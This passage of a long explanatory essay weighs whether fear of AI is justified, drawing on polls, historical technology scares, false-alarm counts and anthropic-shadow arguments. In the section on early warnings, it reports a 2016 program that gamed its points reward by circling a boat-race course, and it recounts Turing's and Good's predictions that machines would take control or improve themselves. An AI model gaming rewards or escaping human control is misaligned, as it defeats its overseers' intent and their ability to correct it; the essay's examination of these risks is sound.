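In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Without an earlier figure for the same question, the poll cannot show whether the incidents increased this concern.

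The poll also asked what worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For many Americans, then, the fear of AI is largely a fear of what other people will do with it. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans optimistic about scientific advances and more inclined to slow AI development than to stop it.

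### Why local differences do not rule out an inherited fear

People who work barefoot grow calluses and office workers mostly don't, although both inherited the same kind of skin. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides use the term "evoked culture" for differences between groups that arise when a mechanism everyone shares responds to different local conditions.

Everyone may inherit a readiness to be wary of capable minds that they cannot control. People who know AI mainly as a homework helper would then seldom have cause for alarm, while people who know it as a weapon or a rival for their jobs would often be afraid. Surveys would find large national differences, even though the readiness was the same everywhere. Cook and Mineka's monkeys are a small-scale example, since they came to fear toy snakes only after watching another monkey panic at one.

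Agreement between countries is also weak evidence that natural selection produced the fear. People in all 20 countries were especially afraid of AI judges, but a judge can send someone to prison, and people anywhere can work out that a bad one is dangerous.

Surveys measure only how much fear people have at one moment, so a better test would compare how fast they learn to fear a robot and a kitchen appliance.

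Twins could show whether genes affect who is more afraid. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, the standard estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

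If, for example, fear of AI correlated at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, its heritability would be 0.30. The polls and experiments described here did not compare relatives, so they can't be used to estimate heritability. Even if the fear were heritable, the genes involved might affect anxiety in general rather than fear of machines in particular.

Heritability also would not show whether the fear evolved. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and many of those who have fewer lost them in accidents. The number of fingers therefore has low heritability, even though genes guide the hand's development. If everyone inherited the same readiness to fear, its heritability would also be near zero.

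## Past fears of new technologies and how they turned out

Past fears of new technologies have a mixed record. Some were groundless, some were right, and others are hard to judge because people took precautions. One of the most popular examples is a legend. Critics who call the fear of AI irrational often compare it with the fears that came to nothing.

### The doctors who said trains cause madness

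Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835. As the story goes, a board of Bavarian doctors had wanted to ban steam travel because they believed the speed would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*. They also wanted a high fence on both sides of the track because they thought even the sight of a passing train could cause the illness. A Gizmodo article presents this as fact and prints a paragraph that supposedly comes from the doctors' study. The article also shows a 1920 magazine item mocking the doctors, so the story is more than a century old.

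In *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“* (2012), the historian Stephan Deutinger calls the doctors' report a legend. He explains that the archive of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences does hold early expert opinions on railways, but they deal with mechanics and cost. In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader, who had trained as a doctor, applied for a patent on an improved railway, and three scholars assessed it for the academy. One thought it would work but would suit only certain districts. Another recommended supporting it because of its value for trade. The third criticised its mechanics and its high cost.

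Baader got his patent, and in 1826 experts from the academy watched trials on a 250-metre track in a palace park and approved. Government officials on another panel made a financial mistake that had nothing to do with madness. They concluded that railways would be profitable only in special cases, but Germany's track grew from 6 kilometres in 1835 to nearly 28,000 in 1875.

Some people in the nineteenth century worried that train travel could harm the mind. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* mentions a suspicion that the speed of express trains was mentally harmful. ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* describes an 1845 joke in the magazine *Punch* that the railways would need their own lunatic asylum. In 1854 an American worried instead about the other passengers. He told *The Times* that he would never travel on an English railway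 without a loaded revolver, in case he had to share a carriage with a madman.

Doctors also blamed trains for physical illnesses. A history of railway accidents from the German publisher Verlag Regionalkultur lists colds caught in tunnels, miscarriages, and hearing loss among railway workers. The hearing loss was plausible, given the noise of the engines and whistles. According to the same book, these objections had little effect on the people who decided whether to build railways, who worried more about money and politics. Investors readily bought shares in 13 German railway companies between 1835 and 1837.

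The longest medical dispute was over "railway spine", a name for the lasting symptoms that some passengers had after accidents. In 1857 the surgeon Frederic Skey suspected some of them were faking. His example, recounted in Hektoen International, was a man who sued over a blow from a baggage cart, went shooting and rowing in the meantime, and still won £2,000. John Eric Erichsen's 1866 book helped persuade doctors that the injuries were real. The surgeon Herbert Page, a leading critic of Erichsen according to Hektoen International, thought some of the symptoms had psychological causes.

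A diagnosis can be wrong about the cause even when the patients are really ill. Doctors no longer diagnose railway spine, but railway accidents were a real danger, and one in France killed about fifty people in 1842. The article *Bicycle face* describes another discarded diagnosis, "telephone tinnitus", which a writer in the *British Medical Journal* blamed in 1889 on long hours of listening on the telephone.

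Other stock examples also need checking. Socrates does criticise writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, by telling a story about an Egyptian king who warns that it will make people forgetful. But a popular quotation in which Socrates complains that children love luxury and have bad manners comes from a Cambridge student's dissertation published in 1907.

### Novels, radio and black holes

When novels became popular in the eighteenth century, critics warned of "reading mania" and linked it to reckless and immoral behaviour. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a similar alarm about radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared how many of them listened to how an alcoholic drinks.

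Preston's evidence was that children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. But nervous children may have sought out frightening stories, or an unhappy home may have caused both their nervousness and the listening. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, so if she had been right, the damage should have been enormous.

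Orben points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas instead of using their phones. The worry about radio faded because parents moved on to newer devices, not because a study showed that radio was safe. The predicted wave of illness never became visible, so it is reasonable to call the fear unfounded, but nobody ruled out smaller harms.

Fears about the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, were answered much more thoroughly. Under some theories of physics, its collisions could create microscopic black holes. In 2008, shortly before the collider started up, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it, arguing that such a black hole might swallow the Earth.

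Physicists replied that a black hole this small should evaporate almost at once. In case that theory was wrong, they also pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see many very old white dwarfs and neutron stars, so cosmic rays evidently do not make black holes that destroy them. The collider has now run for years, and no one has detected a black hole in it.

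### Luddites and automation

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked with knitting frames for generations, so they don't fit the common modern sense of "Luddite" as someone who hates all technology. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut pay. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, objected more directly to machinery, because new machines could do their job.

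Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the machines spread. The croppers' trade disappeared. Pay collapsed over the following decades for handloom weavers, some of whom had joined the protests in Lancashire. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Wages grew much faster after that. The Luddites were therefore right about their own trades. It would also have been right to predict a few decades of slow wage growth for workers in general, but wrong to predict that machines would keep them poor forever.

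A similar fear spread in the United States in the 1960s, when computers began to control factory machines. In 1962 President Kennedy said that maintaining full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. Two years later a group of academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that automated industry would need fewer and fewer people. The group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

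Unemployment then fell, from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. A national commission concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. That describes the decade as a whole fairly well, but lift operators lost their jobs to push-buttons, and dockers lost work to shipping containers. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War also helped lower unemployment, so the fall doesn't show what automation would have done without them.

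### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run better. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system, and at a hearing in 1925 many experts warned that the additive would probably harm public health. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), an equally effective alcohol-based additive was available, and experts considered it cleaner. The United States chose lead anyway, and other countries followed.

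For several decades almost nobody outside the industry studied the effects of leaded petrol. Companies and the researchers they paid said the levels of lead in people's bodies were normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that these levels were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. By the mid-1970s leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. When countries phased it out, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly, which is strong evidence that the petrol had been an important source.

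In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories the next year but did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. The cancers asbestos causes can take decades to appear, so people were still dying of them long after the ban.

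Experts can also be wrong when they offer reassurance. In the 1950s, people in the Japanese town of Minamata fell ill after eating fish contaminated with mercury, which a chemical factory owned by Chisso had released into the bay. Doctors at first missed the harm to unborn children because the medical consensus was that the poison could not cross the placenta. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and soon linked it to the factory, but Chisso kept using the process that caused the pollution until 1968.

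The European Environment Agency, which also re-examined 88 alleged false alarms, concludes that in its historical cases there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. But it reached that conclusion with hindsight. In 1925 the warning about lead was a forecast based on the known effects of higher doses, and opponents could truthfully reply that nobody had measured the harm from exhaust fumes.

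### The year-2000 fault and recombinant DNA

Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1999 became 99. On January 1, 2000, such a program might treat 00 as 1900. Engineers feared that this would disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic, and some people stocked up on food. Governments and companies spent about 300 billion dollars, by common estimates, checking and repairing their systems.

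The failures caused by the Y2K bug were mostly small. One of the more serious affected a US computer system that processed images from spy satellites. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Programmers corrected real faults, some of which would have caused trouble. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so the worst predictions may have been exaggerated. Those countries may also have depended less on old computers, or benefited from software that foreign companies had already fixed.

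In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest work.

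In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and those that seemed too dangerous would have to wait. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 patients with diabetes could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

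No known epidemic has come from this research. The precautions may have prevented an accident in the early years, but later experience suggests that most of the experiments were not very dangerous. Berg and his colleagues could not have known that in 1974, and one purpose of the pause was to find out.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The most extreme of these fears came from physicists building the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released by this fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

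Hans Bethe and others calculated that air hot enough for fusion would radiate energy away faster than the fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The first atomic bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a report the next year and concluded that a chain reaction was unlikely at any temperature. But they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence incomplete.

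According to a well-known anecdote, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of up to three in a million that the bomb would destroy the world. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Bethe denied that anyone had worked out such a probability and said the calculations had shown that such a disaster was impossible.

The physicists had good reason to trust this calculation, but weapons scientists could make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion.

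### Why alarm about technology keeps starting again

In a technology panic, public alarm about a new technology is strong relative to the evidence of harm at the time. Orben asked why such panics recur and why research does so little to settle them. Her answer is a four-stage cycle, which she named after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll the same boulder up a hill forever.

The first stage is panic creation. As a device spreads, people connect it with a change that already worries them, such as youth violence or depression. They also tend to assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little to shape technology. In one study Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Critics usually worry about children or others with little power, and rarely about themselves.

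In the second stage, political outsourcing, politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. Being seen to defend children is popular, and a new device is easier to blame than poverty or bad schools. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and Senator Estes Kefauver took part in a congressional investigation. By then Kefauver was already famous for his televised hearings on organised crime and had first run for president in 1952, which weakens Orben's claim that the comics investigation helped him make his name and run for president.

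Orben calls the third stage "wheel reinvention". Researchers begin by asking whether the device harms children, as if all children used it in the same way. They then find that the effect depends on a child's age and on what the child watches or reads. Later they realise that the influence can run both ways, since an unhappy child may turn to the device for comfort. In 1933, American researchers were already studying how the effects of films varied with age, gender and experience, yet later researchers started again with the broad question for television, video games and social media.

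Researchers start again with each new technology because they organise their work by device and have no general theory for applying earlier findings to new devices. If the psychologists of 1941 had studied the effects of hearing a frightening story alone at bedtime, their results might have been useful for television and phones. Because they studied "radio", their results seemed out of date once radio did. Orben sees promise in research on affordances, the activities a technology makes possible, because different devices often share them.

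In the last stage, the research makes too little progress to guide policy before a newer device attracts attention and money. By then the old one is hard to change. Orben cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new and nobody knows its effects. Once the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it.

The cycle describes the history of children's media well, but Orben supports it with selected examples and does not count the new devices that caused no panic. It also fits some of the other cases badly. The physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had a theory, asked a precise question and answered it within a few years, and the work did not have to start again with each new bomb.

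### When the evidence arrives too late

Five years later, Orben put more of the blame on companies. In a 2025 *Science* paper, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that research on digital harms is too slow to hold technology companies to account. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe a loop in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to university scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Good evidence then comes late or not at all, so governments struggle to regulate. Without regulation, the companies have little reason to pay for better research.

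Matias says that some of the products also change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before it is finished. Companies can then cite the lack of proof as a reason not to act, much as the lead industry did for decades.

Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms, like those some places keep for polluted rivers and car crashes. They also propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing remedies before proving that a product causes harm. The standard would drop further for a company that obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests.

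This is a change of emphasis from 2020, when Orben called it "very extreme" to restrict technologies until their makers prove them safe. The two positions are compatible, since testing a remedy on a small scale is much milder than a ban. But a registry could also add to a panic. Parents who read that a device causes insomnia will report more insomnia, and some of it will be coincidental, so researchers would still need to compare users with similar people who did not use the device.

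### Early warnings about thinking machines

Before 1970, four writers had set out most of the main arguments for fearing intelligent machines. Their predictions about what would happen can be assessed separately from their predictions about when.

| Writer | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 | Machines would become the dominant form of life, and people would serve them | No date |
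| Alan Turing, 1951 | Machines would become more intelligent than people and probably take control | Almost certainly within a thousand years, if at all |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Machines would carry out the wrong purpose too fast for people to stop them | No date |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine cleverer than any human would design still better ones | Probably before 2000 |

Butler, later a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to a newspaper. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and noticed that machines were improving much faster than animals. Because people kept building better machines and depending on them more, he expected that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines would probably treat humans well. The letter ends by calling for the destruction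 of every machine, but its tone is so playful that it is hard to tell how much he meant.

Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took the idea more seriously. In a talk in Manchester around 1951, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he called the danger remote but close enough to cause anxiety. He also predicted that by the end of the century it would be very hard to tell a machine's answers from a person's. No program could manage this reliably in 2000, but many chatbots of the mid-2020s can in a short conversation, about a quarter of a century later than he predicted.

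Wiener was a mathematician who had studied automatic control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, he discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, who understood how it learned but could not foresee every move. Wiener concluded that if people start a machine they can't stop in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He compared this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom does exactly what he ordered.

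This kind of mistake has happened since. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. The case confirms how the mistake arises, but since the researchers could switch the program off, it does not confirm that the mistake will be disastrous.

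Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He did not prove that each improvement would make the next one easy enough to keep the process going. If every gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, progress would slow down.

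Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast was wrong, but this does not refute the argument about what such a machine could do. In 1965 he also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

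These writers borrowed from fiction and contributed to it. Turing cited Butler's novel, Wiener used a fairy tale, and Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

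## What past false alarms say about a new fear

Critics who list old scares about trains, novels and radio usually argue that most alarms about new technology were false, and that the fear of AI is another such alarm, so it is probably false too.

The strongest version of this argument gives people who can't judge the technical evidence a starting estimate. A doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain cough have a cold can reasonably assume a cold at first, then change her mind if an X-ray shows something worse. Likewise, if nine in ten past alarms were false, a newcomer could start by giving the alarm about AI a one in ten chance of being true.

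She should then adjust this base rate for what she learns about AI. If she starts at 10% and finds evidence that is four times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not, her probability rises to about 31%. Evidence that is ten times as probable would raise it to about 53%. The base rate therefore matters most to people who know little about AI.

The smoke-detector principle implies that even a newcomer who learned nothing more should take a one in ten chance of catastrophe seriously. The critics' advice to worry less follows only if true alarms are very rare or the harm would be mild.

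### The argument from coffee

People who make this argument often give a single example instead of a base rate. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to an online thread in which someone argued that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe.

Alexander usually answers that other worries came true. People have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. He compares the coffee argument to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

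He also looked for a better argument behind the example. People who use it might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail, but nobody expected coffee to end the world, and people who feared overpopulation expected many people to die, not everyone. Mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

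Alexander then admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander admits he liked this argument when he heard it, but says an unfriendly reader could reduce it to the claim that one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too.

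Both examples can refute a claim of complete certainty, but few people make that claim. The examples might also remind people of other false alarms, as coffee does with the panics over marijuana and video games. But such reminders are a useful guide only if false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown or could show that they are.

How someone chose the example also matters. An example from a fair survey of past worries would be a little evidence, but one that a speaker picked to suit his case adds almost nothing, since everybody already knew that some worries were groundless. The fear of coffee may not even have been groundless. Alexander adds in a footnote that kings and queens feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that organising in coffee houses did contribute to the French Revolution.

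### Counting alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collects 88 cases in which somebody claimed that a government had regulated needlessly. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, lists a verdict on each case.

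They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified. Another 28 were real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 were unresolved, including mobile phones and brain cancer. In 11 cases no government had regulated the supposed danger. In 7 the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in 6 reducing one danger could have increased another.

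Two of the four false alarms concerned technology in a broad sense. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer by a mechanism that now seems not to occur in people. American regulators were also reluctant for years to allow food to be irradiated to kill bacteria, although later reviews found such food safe to eat.

The other two were about diseases, one of maize and one of people. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the feared epidemic never came.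 Hansen and Tickner call this a false alarm, but they doubt the response was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

Four out of 88, or 4.5%, is not the share of alarms that were false, because the 88 include cases that nobody has settled and cases that the definition ruled out from the start. Other ways of counting give very different figures.

| Cases counted as false | Cases included | Share false |
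|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | All 88 | 4.5% |
| 4 false alarms | 77, leaving out the unregulated alarms | 5% |
| 4 false alarms | 32, made up of real risks and false alarms | 12.5% |
| 4 false alarms and 11 unregulated alarms | 43, made up of these and the real risks | 35% |
| The same 15 and the 32 unresolved cases | 75, made up of these and the real risks | 63% |

Leaving out unregulated alarms makes sense for Hansen and Tickner's question, whether governments regulate too much, but less sense for the question of whether people fear too much. For example, some parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine for fear of autism, and large studies found no link, but the case is not among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Counting all 11 as false goes too far the other way, since a lack of regulation does not show that asbestos in hair dryers was harmless.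 Reaching 63% also requires assuming that every unresolved fear will prove groundless.

The choice of cases is another problem. Most came from four works, several of them by critics of health scares. One was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which Hansen and Tickner cite for 28 of the 88 cases. Its supposed scares included the alarm over nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. American regulators required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks those compounds, rather than banning nitrites, which seems a sensible response to a real problem.

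If nearly a third of the examples critics gave of false alarms were real risks, the critics were poor judges of which alarms were false. But their lists leave out dangers that nobody disputed and fears too odd for anyone to regulate or remember, so the 88 cases can't supply a base rate for alarms in general. Hansen and Tickner go beyond their evidence when they call false alarms "few and far between as compared to false negatives" (missed dangers), because they didn't count missed dangers in the same way.

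### How real the real risks were

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria led Hansen and his co-authors to classify many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. They also treated reported statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

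Some of the verdicts support him. The list classifies the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. But other verdicts seem to understate the risk. The list classifies mad cow disease and its human form as unresolved, although scientists widely accept that people caught the disease from infected beef.

Cox's objection could change the result a great deal. If half of the 28 cases counted as real risks were false alarms, the share of false alarms among the 32 settled cases would rise from 12.5% to 56%. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that false alarms are rare.

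The sociologist Allan Mazur made a smaller count that did not start from critics' complaints. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42%, were not.

Mazur also found that valid warnings usually looked different from false alarms at the start. They were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and to appear when the news was not already full of health scares. Sensational coverage did not distinguish valid warnings from false ones. The fear of AI is hard to classify by these signs, because university researchers and campaigners both issue warnings, and the news is full of other worries about AI.

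Mazur's count contradicts the claim that most alarms were false. The 88 cases support that claim only if we count nearly every doubtful case as a false alarm.

### Which past cases resemble AI

A base rate is useful only if the past cases are similar enough to the new one. The cases chosen for comparison are called a reference class, and AI fits into several.

| Reference class | What AI shares with it | How past alarms turned out |
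|---|---|---|
| Consumer media | People read it, watch it and use it at home | No predicted wave of illness became visible in the best-known cases |
| Industrial hazards | Companies profit from it while other people may bear the harm | Many were right, including those about lead and asbestos |
| Weapons | Governments and criminals can use it to attack people | New weapons killed many people, but none has killed everyone |

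No one seems to have counted the alarms about consumer media. The nearest of the 88 cases concern mobile phones, electric blankets, electromagnetic fields and computer screens. Hansen and Tickner list none of these four as a real risk, though they call three unresolved. About 14 of the 88 cases concern industrial pollution, depending on how broadly one defines it, and Hansen and Tickner list 11 of those as real risks. Two people could therefore draw opposite conclusions about AI from the same list if one classed it as a consumer gadget and the other as an industrial product.

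Whether a past alarm about a weapon was false depends on what it predicted. Warnings that a new weapon will kill people are usually right, because that is the weapon's purpose, but predictions of how many it will kill may be badly wrong. Before the Second World War, British officials expected German bombing to kill about 600,000 people in two months, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Every warning that a weapon would end humanity has so far been wrong or premature. This history therefore gives a base rate near 100% for the prediction that AI will help people kill, and zero for the prediction that it will kill everyone.

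A narrower class of past alarms contains more similar cases, but fewer of them. If half of all alarms about household electronics were right, four randomly chosen alarms would still all be wrong about 6% of the time, so four cases are too few to rule out a high rate of real danger. A class of several hundred cases would give a more stable estimate, but it would have to include alarms about things as different as sweeteners and hydrogen bombs.

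Choosing a past case for comparison is easier when the fear is specific. A parent who worries that a chatbot will make her son lonely can learn something from the history of radio and television. Someone who worries that a company will hide its safety tests can look to lead and asbestos, and someone who worries about terrorists can look to weapons. None of these comparisons helps much with the fear that a machine will pursue its own goals against human wishes, because televisions, asbestos and weapons have no goals. Living things that people released and then could not control, such as rabbits in Australia, may be a closer match, although rabbits cannot plan as such a machine might.

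### Fears that nobody could live to confirm

Fears of extinction are also harder to judge by their record, because nobody would be left to look back on one that came true. Suppose humanity had been warned of ten separate risks, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Survivors would see ten false alarms and might decide that such warnings are always wrong, even though the chance of extinction had been nearly two-thirds.

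| Chance that each risk kills everyone | Chance of surviving all ten | What survivors see |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Ten false alarms |
| 10% | 35% | Ten false alarms |
| 50% | 0.1% | Ten false alarms |

This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. It applies only to fears of extinction or near-extinction. If radio dramas had ruined children's health, people would have been alive to notice, so the effect doesn't justify dismissing the whole record of false alarms. But it does affect the evidence critics cite most often against predictions of doom, which is that civilisation is still here.

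Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the distortion could be for disasters that some people might survive. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. If 1,000 inhabited planets were in this situation, the volcano would erupt on 500 of them, and people would survive on only 50 of those. That would leave 550 planets with people, of which only 50, or about 9%, would have had an eruption. A 50% chance would therefore look like 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

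The distortion grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues think people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They write mainly about natural dangers, and say people can usually learn little from the distant past about dangers that people create.

Ćirković and colleagues recommend using evidence that does not depend on the Earth's own survival. The physicists who checked the safety of the Large Hadron Collider used white dwarfs and neutron stars, whose destruction astronomers could have noticed. But some writers had argued that colliders could not trigger a collapse of empty space itself, because the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because nobody would have been left to observe a collapse.

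### Whether survival is evidence of safety

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this reasoning goes wrong by taking survival for granted when correcting the historical record for missing disasters. Long survival is itself evidence that the danger is small, because people are more likely to survive for a long time if it is.

Suppose the chance of an eruption is only 10% on another 1,000 imaginary planets. The volcano erupts on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those 100. That leaves 910 planets with people, 900 of which have had no eruption.

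Now suppose that you live on a planet with no past eruption and want to know which group it belongs to. The safer group has 900 inhabited planets with a clean record, and the more dangerous group has 500. With no other information, the chance that you live in the safer group is therefore 900 out of 1,400, or about 64%. The answer would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, because the same numbers of planets would still have a clean record. A clean record seems almost useless if you compare only the percentages of inhabited planets that have one, which are 99% in the safer group and 91% in the more dangerous group, but this comparison leaves out the fact that the safer group has more inhabited planets.

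Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose life never depended on its volcanoes. She can treat a long quiet period as evidence that eruptions are rare. Humans have the same information about the volcanoes, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion, even though they could not have lived to see a fatal eruption.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other once in 1,000. If she pulls the trigger and lives, she seems to have excellent evidence that she picked the safer gun, even though she could not have lived to see the other result.

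Anyone who disagrees should be willing to switch guns for a second round. A player who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because she is certain to use the dangerous gun once. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. One commenter, Jonas Moss, first argued that the survivor learns nothing about which gun she has, but later withdrew his objections.

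The dispute is not fully settled, because it depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. The selection effect can reappear if there are very many inhabited planets and people reason as if they were picked at random only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens, and the result changes if the group also includes people who lived earlier. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about such choices. Still, the roulette example is hard to rebut, and it suggests that survival is evidence of safety.

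Survival may still be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the ten past risks each had a 1% chance of killing everyone or each had a 10% chance. If she counts survival as evidence, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 72%. If AI is like the earlier risks, her estimate that it will kill everyone falls from 5.5% to about 3.5%. Surviving ten risks would give her strong reason to reject a 50% chance for each, but it would not be enough to establish whether the right figure is 1% or 10%. And if AI is unlike the earlier risks, their history may be almost no evidence about it.

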